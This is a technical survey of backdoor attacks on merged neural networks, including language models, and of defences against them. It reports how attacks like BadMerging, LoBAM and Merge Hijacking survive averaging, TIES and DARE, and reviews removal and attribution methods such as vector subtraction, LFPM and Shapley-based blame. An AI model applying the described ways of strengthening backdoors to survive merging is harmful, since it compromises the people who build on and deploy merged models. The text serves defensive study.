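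Merge Hijacking, which also strengthens the backdoor part, reached an ASR of 100 per cent under task arithmetic on all three models and between 89 and 97 per cent under the other rules. It worked on the two clean contributors' tasks as well as on the attacker's. When Yuan and colleagues varied the attacker's share of the merge, ASR was low at very small shares, as expected from dilution, but already high at 0.2. In a more realistic test, they merged a backdoored Llama 3.1 model with two publicly available mathematics models, and ASR was 81 per cent on sentence comparison and 77 per cent on mathematics problems.

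Strengthening the backdoor makes the uploaded model worse at its advertised task. Yuan and colleagues tried LoBAM at two strengths on Llama-3-8B. After merging, the weaker setting gave an ASR of at most 0.4 per cent and the stronger one gave 100 per cent. But the uploaded model scored 6 per cent on its advertised task at the weaker setting and 0 at the stronger, so anyone who tested it before merging would have rejected it. On Qwen and Mistral, the weaker setting gave an ASR of about 72 to 88 per cent, which suggests that the strength needed for the backdoor to survive merging varies a good deal between base models.

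They also report an ASR of 0 for BadMerging, but this is weak evidence about whether its mechanism works in language models, because they left out the trigger optimisation it depends on and the backdoor had failed before merging.

### Averaging, sign election and random dropping

Plain averaging and task arithmetic each shrink the whole backdoored task vector by a single factor. With averaging, the factor falls as more models are merged, from 0.17 for six models to 0.05 for twenty, while task arithmetic may keep λ = 0.3 in both cases. In the illustration, averaging with four or more clean models suppresses the payload. Task arithmetic at 0.3 never does, unless the added models lower the starting margin.

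TIES shrinks the backdoored model's changes unevenly, because it may keep the change to a weight in full or remove it entirely. Suppose that trimming removes 40 per cent of the push of 10, the sign vote goes against the backdoored model on half of the rest, and no other model has changed the remaining weights in the same direction. A push of 3 remains. With λ = 1, the margin is +1, compared with −0.3 for a plain average of six models. With λ = 0.3, which Zhang and colleagues used for TIES, it is −1.1. TIES can therefore preserve a backdoor that averaging would suppress, or suppress one that task arithmetic would keep.

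Experiments with TIES also give mixed results. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, ordinary backdoors were less effective under TIES than under task arithmetic. Dynamic Backdoor's ASR fell from 21 to 13 per cent on CIFAR100 and from 25 to 5 per cent on ImageNet100. But the ASR of BadMerging's trigger without any poisoned training rose from 18 to 52 per cent on CIFAR100. The researchers attribute this rise to TIES producing merges closer to the base model, where this trigger is most effective. For BadMerging planted with LoRA, Yin and colleagues found a higher ASR under TIES than under plain averaging in four of six comparisons and a lower one in two.

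The merging rule can also affect how well later clean-up works. According to *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026), two clean-up methods worked on models merged with task arithmetic or DARE but left the attack success rate above 80 per cent on TIES merges.

DARE's rescaling leaves the expected push unchanged, but chance now plays a part. If n weights contribute equally to the push and their effects simply add up, the standard deviation of the push, as a fraction of its mean, is

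√( p / ((1 − p) n) )

where p is the share of entries that DARE drops. With p = 0.9, this comes to 3 per cent for a backdoor spread over 10,000 weights and 95 per cent for one that depends on ten. DARE would hardly disturb the first backdoor, but it could easily delete the second or make it stronger.

Yuan and colleagues found that DARE lowered ASR only slightly, to between 93 and 96 per cent, compared with 100 per cent under task arithmetic. But they dropped only a fifth of the entries, and DARE's users often drop far more. Model Breadcrumbs lowered ASR slightly further, to between 89 and 93 per cent, perhaps because it removes extreme entries that held part of the backdoor. Their paper prints identical Breadcrumbs results for Qwen and Mistral, possibly by mistake. The choice of merging rule also seems to matter little for attacks that need several contributors, since *When Safe Models Merge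 into Danger* (2026) reports similar levels of harm under task arithmetic, DARE and TIES.

### Merging as a remedy

If merging dilutes backdoors, a defender might merge models deliberately. In *Here's a Free Lunch*, Arora, He and colleagues (2024) propose averaging a suspicious model with others that do the same job. Their main experiments used BERT classifiers and five kinds of backdoor, whose triggers ranged from rare words to unusual sentence structures.

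On a film-review dataset, the average attack success rate was 95 per cent before merging. Averaging the five backdoored models with one clean model lowered it to 23 per cent, with clean accuracy at 93 per cent. A clean model scored 18 per cent, because it sometimes gives a review the attacker's label by mistake. The merge had therefore removed nearly all of the backdoors' effect. Averaging the five backdoored models without the clean one worked almost as well. Each had a different trigger, so for any one trigger the other four models behaved much like clean ones.

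Merging also worked against backdoors in larger language models. One backdoored model produced a malicious string on 98.5 per cent of triggered prompts, and averaging it with a single clean model reduced this to 2 per cent. TIES offered no clear advantage over averaging. In the six-model merges of film-review classifiers, the mean ASR was 22.8 per cent with TIES and 23.1 per cent with averaging.

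Merging with a single clean model was often not enough to remove the backdoor. The next table shows the results of Arora and colleagues averaging the backdoored film-review classifier with clean sentiment classifiers trained on various datasets.

| Clean models in the average | ASR, rare-word trigger | ASR, inserted-sentence trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Same dataset | 59% | 35% |
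| IMDB film reviews | 99.5% | 99% |
| Yelp reviews | 85% | 73% |
| Amazon reviews | 78% | 24% |
| IMDB, Yelp and Amazon | 13% | 5% |

The backdoored model had a coefficient of 0.5 in every merge with a single partner, but the results ranged from almost no effect to a reduction of three quarters, so the coefficient alone does not determine the outcome. The similarity of the training data may matter, but it cannot be the only factor, because the IMDB model was also trained on film reviews and helped least.

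Training length also affected ASR. When Arora and colleagues averaged a model trained on poisoned data for nine passes with a clean model trained for three, ASR remained at 67 per cent, far above the other combinations of training lengths. Longer training probably changed the backdoored model's weights more, giving it more influence on the merged model. ASR was much less sensitive to training length when the merge included all five backdoored models and the clean one.

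### When a backdoor survives

Evidence for merging as a remedy and evidence for merging as a risk both show that ordinary backdoors usually disappear when the merge includes enough other models, whether or not those models are for the same task. Arora and colleagues found that averaging also removed a backdoor designed to survive later fine-tuning. Resistance to fine-tuning does not seem to carry over to merging, which makes sense because an attacker can prepare a backdoor for further training without making its effect any stronger.

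The results differ for backdoors built to withstand a small merging coefficient, either because the trigger already works on the base model or because the backdoor part is unusually strong. Arora and colleagues did not test such backdoors, but Zhang and colleagues found that BadMerging's success rate stayed above 90 per cent after averaging models for the same task, which is essentially the proposed remedy. Whether this also holds for language models is still open, because Yuan and colleagues merged models for different tasks and so did not combine the backdoored model with several clean models trained on the attacked task.

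Merging protects best against a given backdoor when the coefficient is small, several clean models for the same task are included, and the backdoored model has not trained for much longer than the others. Merging models for different tasks with task arithmetic offers less protection, because the coefficient stays the same as more models are added and most of the models do not protect the attacked task.

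The contributors' backdoors must also be independent of one another. Arora and colleagues allowed other models in the merge to be compromised, but only with different triggers. Public models are often fine-tuned from one another, so three of ten contributors might come from the same backdoored model. In a plain average, each would have a coefficient of 0.1, too small on its own to produce the payload in the illustration. But if all three had kept the same backdoor part, the copies would add up to the equivalent of λ = 0.3, which is enough to produce the payload.

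## Adding and subtracting a backdoor as a vector

Copies of a backdoor add up across a merge only if the backdoor behaves like a vector that can be scaled, added and subtracted. Pawlak and colleagues treated the difference between a backdoored and a clean fine-tune as such a vector. They added it to models, compared it with other backdoor vectors and tried to remove unknown backdoors by subtraction.

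### Adding and comparing backdoor vectors

Pawlak and colleagues added a backdoor vector (BV) to a clean model at increasing strength λ. The attack success rate (ASR) rose sharply while accuracy held steady. They then measured the cosine similarity between pairs of vectors, using CLIP-based image classifiers. BadMerging represents backdoors with an inherent trigger, and BadNets represents those with an injected one.

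| Vectors compared | CIFAR100 | ImageNet100 | TinyImageNet100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary task vectors, same task | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| BadMerging backdoor vectors | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| BadNets backdoor vectors | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| One BadMerging and one BadNets vector | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.57 |

Backdoor vectors for inherent triggers resemble one another more than ordinary task vectors do. Pawlak and colleagues infer that these backdoors share a structure, because every such trigger exploits weaknesses of the same base model.

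If two backdoor vectors are computed by subtracting the same clean fine-tune, its random deviations appear in both and can alone produce a similarity of about 0.5. The gap in similarity between inherent and injected triggers, 0.21 to 0.26 on all three datasets, is therefore better evidence of shared structure than the high values themselves.

### Why transfer between backdoors is lopsided

Adding a second backdoor vector often strengthened the first backdoor, an effect that Pawlak and colleagues call positive backdoor transfer. The effect was strong when the two backdoors differed only in random seed or in which corner of the image held the patch, and weaker when they had different target classes or came from different tasks.

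The effect was also asymmetric. Adding a small amount of a BadNets vector raised the ASR of a BadMerging trigger, but a BadMerging vector did not do the same for a BadNets trigger. Similarly, the vector for a patch covering 0.5 per cent of the image raised the ASR of a 1 per cent patch much more than the 1 per cent vector raised the ASR of the smaller patch.

Different starting margins might explain this asymmetry. Cosine similarity cannot, since it is the same in both directions. Suppose each vector adds 1 to the other trigger's margin. An inherent trigger that starts at −0.5 then produces the payload, whereas an injected trigger that starts at −6 only reaches −5 and does not. Transfer is lopsided even though the vectors affect each other's margins equally. Transfer measured by ASR is therefore weak evidence of how much of the weight change two backdoors share, unless one also measures the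 margins.

### Injected and inherent triggers after merging

The two kinds of trigger differ far more after merging. Pawlak and colleagues merged one backdoored model with clean models for the same task or for different ones. For task arithmetic, they set λ to 0.1 when merging ten models, which amounts to plain averaging, and to 0.2 when merging six.

| Merge | Injected, CIFAR100 | Injected, ImageNet100 | Inherent, CIFAR100 | Inherent, ImageNet100 |
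|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten models, same task, averaging | 0.2% | 0.3% | 27% | 84% |
| Ten models, same task, TIES | 0.2% | 0.3% | 58% | 67% |
| Six models, same task, task arithmetic | 0.3% | 0.4% | 35% | 97% |
| Six models, different tasks, task arithmetic | 2.0% | 0.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

Accuracy barely changed when the backdoored model replaced a clean one. With ten CIFAR100 models, for example, it was 89.7 per cent in both cases.

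The CIFAR100 figure of 27 per cent is much lower than the rate above 90 per cent that Zhang and colleagues found for BadMerging after averaging models for one task. The cause of the gap is unclear. The choice of target class may matter, since Pawlak and colleagues averaged their results over five target classes and found a standard deviation of 12 points.

The inherent trigger's success also depends on the base model. On ViT-L-14, a larger version of CLIP, the trigger succeeded on only 0.1 per cent of CIFAR100 images and 0.3 per cent of ImageNet100 images after averaging ten models. On ConvNeXt, a network with a different architecture, it succeeded on 11 per cent of CIFAR100 images and 4 per cent of ImageNet100 images. Pawlak and colleagues suspect that patch size explains the ViT-L-14 result. The trigger is 22 pixels wide, so it can fit inside one of the default model's 32-pixel square patches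 but not inside one of ViT-L-14's 14-pixel patches.

An injected trigger can survive merging if the attacker makes the backdoor component strong enough. One strengthened version reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 100 per cent in merges of six models. The same kind of trigger had no effect in merges of only clean models, so in that case the vulnerability came entirely from the attacker's contribution.

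### The part that no contributor supplied

Zhang and colleagues found that inherent triggers still worked when they left the backdoored model out and merged only clean ones. In tests by Pawlak and colleagues, such triggers weakened as more clean models for the attacked task were added to the merge, but not when the added models were for different tasks.

Zhu and colleagues used BadMerging to attack a car-recognition task through a backdoored CIFAR100 model. The trigger worked on 79 per cent of the images they gave to a separate car model that had not been backdoored or merged.

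Part of such a backdoor therefore lies in the base model rather than in any contributor's update. Searching the ten task vectors of a merge could identify the contributor that made the trigger more effective, but it could not find the part in the base model.

The share of the effect that lies in the base model varies. When Zhu and colleagues repeated the attack on ViT-L/14, the trigger worked on only 0.4 per cent of images in the separate car model but on 85 per cent in the merged model. The backdoored model may have supplied most of the effect, or fine-tuning on cars may have repaired a weakness in the base model that returned when merging diluted the repair. Testing the trigger on a merge without the backdoored model would help distinguish these explanations.

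### Subtracting a generic backdoor vector

If backdoors share a common structure, a defender might weaken an unknown backdoor by subtracting a known one. Pawlak and colleagues trained their own backdoor with a plain white square as the trigger, computed its vector and subtracted a multiple of it during merging. The defender does not need to know the attacker's data, target class or trigger.

The table shows what subtraction did to BadMerging in the merges of ten models for the same task.

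| Strength of subtraction | ASR, CIFAR100 | Accuracy, CIFAR100 | ASR, ImageNet100 | Accuracy, ImageNet100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3% | 89.7% | 84.0% | 85.9% |
| 0.1 | 25.6% | 89.8% | 78.8% | 85.9% |
| 0.3 | 20.7% | 89.6% | 66.8% | 85.5% |
| 0.5 | 11.1% | 89.1% | 50.7% | 85.2% |

At the standard strength of 0.3, subtraction cut the attack success rate (ASR) by about a quarter on CIFAR100 and a fifth on ImageNet100. A different injected pattern did slightly better, leaving ASRs of 16.6 and 65.3 per cent respectively. Against a strengthened form of BadMerging, subtracting the white-square vector lowered ASR from 97.2 to 94.7 per cent on CIFAR100 and hardly at all on ImageNet100. Pawlak and colleagues describe the method as a simple baseline.

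Geometry suggests one reason for the partial effect. If two vectors have a cosine similarity of c, subtracting the best possible multiple of one from the other leaves a remainder whose length is

√(1 − c²)

of the original. The similarities between BadMerging and BadNets vectors were 0.50 on CIFAR100 and 0.67 on ImageNet100, so at least 86 and 75 per cent of the length would remain. Length is only a rough guide to the effect on ASR, but a generic vector clearly cannot cancel most of an unknown one.

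Even a perfect match would have a limited effect. Under averaging or task arithmetic, subtracting the attacker's exact backdoor vector, scaled by its merging coefficient, gives

θ_merged − λ_j · BV_j = the same merge with a clean fine-tune in place of the backdoored one

An inherent trigger would still work on that model to some extent. Partial removal could therefore reflect a poor match between the vectors, a weakness in the base model, or both, and the remaining ASR is not enough to tell which. The reduction also does not prove that the two backdoors occupy the same weights. Pawlak and colleagues do not report a control like Khilar's random tokens, such as subtracting an unrelated vector of the same size.

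Stronger subtraction greatly reduces accuracy. Zhu and colleagues tested the method on merges of six models for different tasks and, after tuning, chose a strength of 2.0. ASR on the car task fell from 98 to 64 per cent, but average accuracy also fell, from 64 to 43 per cent. On ViT-L/14, subtraction raised ASR from 85 to 90 per cent. A generic backdoor vector evidently contains much that ordinary tasks depend on, and its overlap with an unknown backdoor does not carry over reliably to another base model.

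### Moving the correction from weights to features

Zhu and colleagues attribute these results to the difficulty of separating clean and backdoor parts in the weights. Their own method, Linear Feature Path Minimization (LFPM), trains an additional model to counteract the backdoor and merges it with the compromised one:

θ′ = θ_base + (1 − α) Δθ_merged + α Δθ_anti

Here Δθ_anti is the task vector of the additional model and α is its share. The correction is still applied to the weights, but the training objective is defined on features, the internal vectors from which the model computes its class scores.

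The defender doesn't know the trigger, so LFPM tries to build a substitute. It first looks for a small set of feature directions, 16 out of 512 in the experiments, that the merged model doesn't need for classifying clean images. It then learns a prompt, a set of extra input vectors that accompany each image. The prompt should change the merged model's features strongly and consistently along those 16 directions while leaving the base model's other features nearly unchanged. It is meant to imitate a trigger, which changes the model's answer without changing what the picture shows.

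In the second stage, the additional model learns to classify both clean images and images with the prompt correctly. At each step, the algorithm searches for the small change to the prompt that most disrupts classification and trains against it. It also mixes the features of the merged and additional models and trains for correct classification from the mixture. If mixed weights produce mixed features, this should make the merged weights resistant too, without building and testing every intermediate model. The training used 10,000 images from ImageNet.

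The table compares LFPM with subtraction. Each cell gives ASR on the car task, followed by average accuracy across the six tasks.

| Backdoor and base model | No defence | Subtraction | LFPM |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadMerging, ViT-B/32 | 98% / 64% | 64% / 43% | 0.5% / 59% |
| LoBAM, ViT-B/32 | 86% / 58% | 9% / 39% | 4% / 54% |
| BadMerging, ViT-L/14 | 85% / 65% | 90% / 59% | 0.9% / 62% |
| BadMerging adapted to resist LFPM, ViT-B/32 | 100% / 63% | 80% / 44% | 2% / 57% |

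LFPM also worked against BadMerging when models were merged by plain averaging, TIES or DELLA, with ASR at about 1 per cent in each case. In the standard test, LFPM lowered accuracy from 62 to 46 per cent on satellite images and from 43 to 33 per cent on traffic signs, but hardly changed it on CIFAR100 and pet breeds.

These results are much stronger than those of subtraction, but they don't locate the backdoor. LFPM brought ASR down to 0.5 per cent, whereas the same trigger succeeded on 79 per cent of images in the clean car model. LFPM must therefore have repaired a weakness the clean model already had, rather than just removing what the attacker added. It does this by training the model to resist a class of disturbances, which can work wherever the original mechanism is.

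An ablation test (leaving out one component at a time) provides evidence against treating the 16 feature directions as the backdoor's location. In this test, ASR was 3.9 per cent without the step that finds them and 1.1 per cent with the complete method, while average accuracy was 55.2 and 58.7 per cent respectively. The directions mainly protected ordinary performance, and LFPM could suppress nearly all of the backdoor without them. Leaving out the training on mixed features raised ASR far more, to 40 per cent.

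### Resetting weights to their base values

Yang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace*, try to find the harmful weights. Their method, Defense-Aware Merging, learns two masks that select entries of the task vectors, and resets those entries to their values in the base model. One mask is for weights on which the tasks interfere with one another, and the other is for weights related to a backdoor. To find the backdoor-related weights, the method constructs an input perturbation for each task as a stand-in for the unknown trigger, and assumes that these weights are especially sensitive to it. The method needs only unlabelled images.

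Yang and colleagues merged backdoored and clean models for six image-classification tasks. The next table compares their method with the most accurate existing merging method in each test. It also gives the ASR of clean models before merging, because the triggers made even those models predict the attacker's label fairly often.

| Backdoored models | Tasks measured | ASR, clean models | ASR, existing merge | ASR, Defense-Aware Merging |
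|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of six | The two backdoored tasks | 33% | 71% | 64% |
| Two of six | All six | 25% | 38% | 36% |
| Four of six | The four backdoored tasks | 22% | 45% | 34% |
| Four of six | All six | 25% | 45% | 36% |

Average accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. With four backdoored models, the method removed roughly half of the excess attack success rate (ASR) over clean models on the attacked tasks. With two, it removed only about a sixth, and ASR on one of the two tasks, EuroSAT satellite images, was still 86 per cent.

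Adding clean models for the attacked tasks helped more than the mask did. With two backdoored models, adding one clean model for each attacked task and taking a simple average of the models for the same task gave an average ASR of 30 per cent, compared with 36 per cent for the mask alone. Using the mask as well lowered it to 25 per cent.

The mask also does not reliably show where the backdoor is. In practice, Yang and colleagues set the two masks equal to make the optimisation easier, so the shared mask may select a weight only because of task interference. The same mask applies to every task vector, so it cannot identify which contributor the backdoor came from. The published objective also rewards confident predictions on disturbed images, whether or not they are correct.

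Yang and colleagues use "backdoor transfer" to mean a rise in ASR on a clean contributor's task after merging, which is different from Pawlak and colleagues' effect. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, the separate clean model gave the attacker's label to 36 per cent of images with the trigger. After it was averaged with two backdoored models and three other clean ones, the merged model did so for 73 per cent. Yang and colleagues suggest that the models share a region of weights that serves several tasks, so a backdoor in this region affects all of them. But averaging also dilutes the clean SVHN model, which would weaken its resistance to the trigger even if the backdoored models contributed nothing on that task. A merge using clean versions of the two backdoored models would have separated these effects.

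### The additivity assumption

All three approaches assume that one can add a backdoor to a model or remove it without changing the rest of the model much. Pawlak and colleagues assume that task vectors combine linearly, which they list as a limitation of their work. Zhu and colleagues write the merged task vector as a clean part plus a backdoor part. Yang and colleagues divide the entries of the task vectors into those they keep and those they reset.

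As a statement about weights, additivity is trivial, because one can write any vector as a sum of two others. The defences need a stronger property, which is that the effects add up too. If u is the clean part, v the backdoor part and f a score such as the payload's margin on a triggered image, the interaction between the parts is

I = f(θ + u + v) − f(θ + u) − f(θ + v) + f(θ)

When I is zero, v has the same effect with or without u, so someone who knew v could subtract it without changing the effect of u. The effect of v depends on the other weights when I is large, so a backdoor vector from one model may have a different effect in another.

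Accuracy stayed level as λ grew, which supports additivity for ordinary images. The evidence for triggered images is weaker because ASR reaches 100 per cent long before the margin stops growing, which hides most of the interaction. Zhu and colleagues tested a related form of linearity by comparing the features of interpolated models with the same interpolation of the original models' features. The two agreed along the whole path before the main LFPM training, but afterwards only for α between about 0.6 and 1. The defence still worked in the BadMerging experiments, which used α = 0.5, just outside that range, so its success does not confirm the linearity that motivated it.

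Measuring I directly would require four models: the base alone, the base with the clean part of a contribution added, the base with the backdoor part added, and the base with both. None of the three studies reports this test. All of their experiments used image classifiers, and Pawlak and colleagues leave open whether the vector description applies to large language models.

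## Finding which contributed model brought the backdoor

A developer who finds a backdoor in a merged model and still has every model that went into it can change the mixture, merge again and see whether the payload still appears. Someone who has only the merged model and its base cannot do this.

### Leaving out one contributor

Suppose the developer has all the contributors and some inputs that contain the trigger, perhaps from the incident that exposed the backdoor. The leave-one-out score of contributor i is

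blame_i = ASR(all models) − ASR(all models except i)

Ten contributors require eleven merges, none of which involves training.

The scores depend on what happens to the missing model's coefficient. In the earlier example of ten models in a plain average, suppose three carry the same backdoor part. The margin is −2 + 10λ, where λ is now the combined coefficient of those three. At λ = 0.3 the payload appears. If the developer removes one of the three and leaves the other coefficients at 0.1, λ falls to 0.2, the margin falls to zero and the payload disappears, so each of the three gets full blame. If the developer instead averages the nine remaining models afresh, each coefficient rises to 1/9, the margin is about +0.2 and the payload stays, so none of the three gets any blame. Leaving the other coefficients unchanged is usually better, because the removed share goes back to the base model instead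 of to the other contributed models.

Inherent triggers cause a different problem because they can work without the backdoored model. In the BadMerging tests on CIFAR100, leave-one-out would attribute only two points of ASR to that model, whereas replacing it with a clean CIFAR100 model lowered ASR by 80 points. Replacement keeps knowledge of the task in the merge, so it better isolates the effect of the poisoned training, but it requires a clean model for the same task.

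### Backdoors that need two contributors

*From Purity to Peril* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) showed that models whose attack success rate is at chance level on their own can produce a merged model with a rate near 100 per cent. In such a case, testing each contributed model separately would find no backdoor.

Suppose contributors A and B produce a backdoor only together. ASR is 0 for the base model, for A alone and for B alone, and 1 when the merge includes both. Leaving out either one lowers ASR from 1 to 0, so each gets a blame score of 1. The scores add up to 2, twice the total effect.

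The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, avoids this double counting. It adds the contributors one at a time, records how much ASR rises when each one joins, and averages over all possible orders. If A joins first, the rise comes when B joins. If B joins first, it comes when A joins. Each therefore gets a half. For n contributors the formula is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

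where S runs over every group that excludes i, and v(S) is the ASR after merging that group. *Compositional RL* (2026), which uses the Shapley value to credit language models that work together, lists four properties that only this rule has in combination. The shares add up to the total effect, interchangeable contributors get equal shares, a contributor that never changes the outcome gets nothing, and shares add when games are combined.

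The table compares the two scores in three simple cases.

| Case | Leave-one-out, A and B | Shapley, A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Only A carries the backdoor | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| The backdoor needs both | 1 and 1 | ½ and ½ |
| Either one is enough | 0 and 0 | ½ and ½ |

Leave-one-out misses the backdoor when A and B both carry copies of it. *Beyond forecast leaderboards* (2024) describes a milder form of this effect in forecasting, where a model adds less to a group whose members already supply the same information. The Shapley value identifies both carriers but assigns them the same shares whether the backdoor needs both models or either one is enough. The developer has to know which is true, because removing one contributor eliminates the backdoor in the first case but leaves it at full strength in the second. It is therefore worth keeping the ASR of each combination as well as the final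 shares.

An apparent joint effect may also come from the way ASR is measured, because an attack counts as successful only when the margin is above zero. Suppose the margin starts at −3 and each contributor adds 2. Either model alone brings it to −1 and both together bring it to +1, so the backdoor appears to need both models. But each contributor adds 2 to the margin regardless of the other, so leave-one-out and Shapley agree when computed on the margin. In a real interaction, each might add nothing alone and the pair might add 4. ASR would be the same in both cases, so the developer would have to measure the payload's probability to tell them apart.

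The base model may already have a substantial ASR for inherent triggers. The contributors' Shapley values add up to the merged model's ASR minus the base model's, so the contributors are not blamed for the base model's weakness.

The main difficulty is the number of merges, since ten contributors form 1,024 groups and twenty form more than a million. *Acoustic Model Optimization over Multiple Data Sources* (2024) merges only randomly chosen groups of speech-recognition models and estimates Shapley values from the differences in accuracy. *Souper-Model* (2025) computes Shapley values for language models in a weight average, using benchmark scores. Both papers measure useful skills rather than backdoors. The calculation is the same for an unwanted behaviour, but a backdoor with a sharp threshold may need more sampled groups than a skill that improves gradually.

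### Scoring contributors without the trigger

Both scores require inputs that contain the trigger. In *DiffSafeMerge*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) try to rate contributors without such inputs. They work with diffusion models, which generate a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. At each step, the network predicts the noise in the current image. When the starting noise contains the trigger, a backdoored model generates a fixed picture chosen by the attacker, which is a hat or a cat in these experiments.

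To use DiffSafeMerge, the defender needs all the contributed models, a trusted copy of the base, the intended merging coefficients and a few clean images (eight for one dataset and four for the other). The defender is not allowed to reject a suspicious model outright.

1. For each contributor and each group of layers (a block), it builds the merged model with and without that contributor's changes to that block. It repeats this at several merging ratios, which for two models are 25:75, 50:50 and 75:25.
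2. It gives both versions the same noisy images and measures how removing the changes alters the predicted noise. It does the same after disturbing the input with extra noise, a patch, a mask or a texture. The first difference subtracted from the second leaves the part of the response that is due to the disturbance.
3. A block's risk score is high if this response is large compared with the response to clean images and points in a similar direction at different merging ratios. The score is lower if removing the changes makes the model worse at denoising clean images.
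4. It reduces the contributor's coefficient in each block from α to α(1 − ηa), where a is the risk on a scale from 0 to 1 and η is the overall strength. With α = 0.5, a = 0.8 and η = 1, the new coefficient is 0.1. The removed share goes back to the base model, and a cap limits the total change in each block.
5. It tries five values of η and keeps the largest one that raises the denoising loss on clean images by no more than 2 per cent.

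The scores are relative, so unless all of them are practically zero, the contributor with the riskiest block gets a risk of at least 0.7 in every block. At full strength, that contributor loses at least 70 per cent of its changes, even if every contributor is clean. The ranking therefore cannot show that a whole set of models is clean.

Zhang and colleagues tested 14 merges, each an equal average of two models, with four kinds of attack. Ordinary averaging alone brought ASR to zero in ten. Of the other four, one had an ASR of 0.2 per cent, and three, all of which used a version of BadMerging, had ASRs between 48 and 100 per cent. DiffSafeMerge reduced all four to zero in three repetitions.

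The next table gives results for one of the BadMerging cases, which the researchers also used to tune their settings. FID measures how far pictures generated without the trigger are from real ones, so lower is better.

| Treatment | ASR | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 100% | 435 |
| DiffSafeMerge | 0% | 57 |
| Trusted base model alone | 0% | 52 |
| Equal shrinkage of all blocks | 0% | 52 |
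| Shrinkage of random blocks, three draws | 0% | 56, 82 and 95 |
| DiffSafeMerge with coefficients rescaled to sum to one | 100% | 438 |
| DiffSafeMerge with 16 clean images instead of 8 | 100% | 131 |

Shrinking random blocks removed the backdoor as completely as shrinking the blocks with high risk scores. Equal shrinkage also removed it as completely and produced slightly better pictures, so the amount of shrinkage probably mattered more than its location. Rescaling the coefficients, which restores the total weight of the contributors, brought the backdoor back. The failure with 16 clean images is harder to explain, since more data should have made the scores more reliable.

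The base model alone also produced better pictures than DiffSafeMerge, so FID is a poor measure of whether the contributors' useful skills survived. The ordinary average is also an odd example of a backdoored model. Its FID was 435, compared with 46 to 49 for merges with the other attacks on the same dataset, so its pictures were visibly bad even without the trigger.

These results don't show that the risk scores can identify which contributed model was backdoored. Both models in the table's merge were backdoored, so that merge can't test whether the scores distinguish a backdoored model from a clean one. Seven of the 14 merges combined a clean model with a backdoored one, but the researchers don't report how often the backdoored model received the higher score. They also describe their block scores as an explanation of the method rather than a causal location of the backdoor.

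The closest work on identifying a malicious contributor comes from federated learning, in which many clients repeatedly send model updates to a server that combines them. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) introduces FLForensics, a method for identifying the clients that poisoned a model, and reports accurate results even against attackers who adapted to it. These results may not apply to merging finished models, where the developer has only one update from each contributor.

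### When only the merged model remains

For example, two contributed models might be merged with coefficients of 0.5 each. If subtracting the base from the merged model gives a change of (+0.003, +0.001) in two weights, at least two different combinations of changes in the contributed models could have produced it.

| | Contributor 1 | Contributor 2 | Half of each, added |
|---|---|---|---|
| First history | (0.006, 0) | (0, 0.002) | (0.003, 0.001) |
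| Second history | (0.004, 0.004) | (0.002, −0.002) | (0.003, 0.001) |

Suppose increasing the second weight activates the backdoor. In the first history, contributor 2 is responsible. In the second, contributor 1 is responsible and contributor 2 worked against the backdoor. The merged model is identical in both histories, so no test of its behaviour or weights can distinguish them.

Infinitely many other combinations of contributed updates would produce the same merged weights. For any vector d, adding d to Δθ_1 and subtracting (λ_1/λ_2)d from Δθ_2 leaves the sum Σ λ_i Δθ_i unchanged. With two contributors and seven billion weights, seven billion values remain undetermined even when the coefficients are known. Subtracting a generic backdoor vector avoids this problem only because it does not try to identify the contributor.

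Some methods recover individual models from a merged one, but they rely on information saved beforehand. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Recover Task Experts from a Multi-Task Merged Model*, train a small module that predicts what to add to the merged weights for each task. The module restores over 95 per cent of the original models' performance, but its training uses those models' weights as targets. *Towards Reversible Model Merging For Low-rank Weights* (2025) stores a compact set of directions and each task's coefficients along them. A developer could keep such a record when merging, in case a backdoor turned up later. Neither paper tested whether the recovered models keep their backdoors, and a compact record that preserves accuracy might still lose a small component that carries a backdoor.

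### Recovering the list of contributors

Many merges use public models, so an investigator may be able to guess the contributors. The investigator then has to solve for only a few coefficients instead of billions of weight changes. For example, if the candidates' task vectors are (0.006, 0) and (0, 0.002), only coefficients of 0.5 and 0.5 produce a merged weight change of (0.003, 0.001). In a real model, a wrong list of candidates usually leaves a large part of the change unexplained.

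*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) fits these coefficients by least squares. It reads the same sample of weight positions from every model, which means reading 100 to 300 megabytes for a model with seven billion weights instead of about 15 gigabytes. For Monarch-7B, which merges three models using DARE and TIES, it recovered coefficients of 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291, compared with published values of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. In another merge, whose proportions varied by layer, the fitted attention coefficients had a correlation of 0.999 with the published curve.

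The fit is less reliable when candidates resemble one another. Two of Monarch-7B's parents had task vectors with a correlation of 0.987, and the tool issued a warning that their shares could not be separated well. The same problem could arise with a backdoored copy of a popular fine-tune, which may be almost identical to the original. The fit is also misleading when the list of candidates is incomplete. When Bin Adil and Aamir left out one model's true parent and included its grandparents instead, the fit assigned a coefficient of 0.44 to a grandparent, although the tool did not classify the model as a merge.

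Other methods measure how similar a merged model is to possible parents. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) identified both parents of every pairwise average of three image models. *AttnDiff* (2026) reports similarities of at least 0.95 between a merged language model and each of its three parents. Such scores can establish that a model was part of the merge, but when every parent scores high, they don't help identify which one brought the backdoor. *Witness Overlap* (2026) points out that similarity does not reveal which of two related models came first. An investigator would need to know this if several contributors had inherited the same backdoor.

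Owners can also plant a fingerprint in a model before releasing it, typically a secret prompt with a chosen reply. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025), more than 60 per cent of 1,024 such fingerprints survived merging with one other model when the fingerprinted model had at least half the weight in the merge. *MergePrint* (2024) trains fingerprints to survive merging. Fingerprints help only if the contributor cooperated, and an anonymous attacker has little reason to do so.

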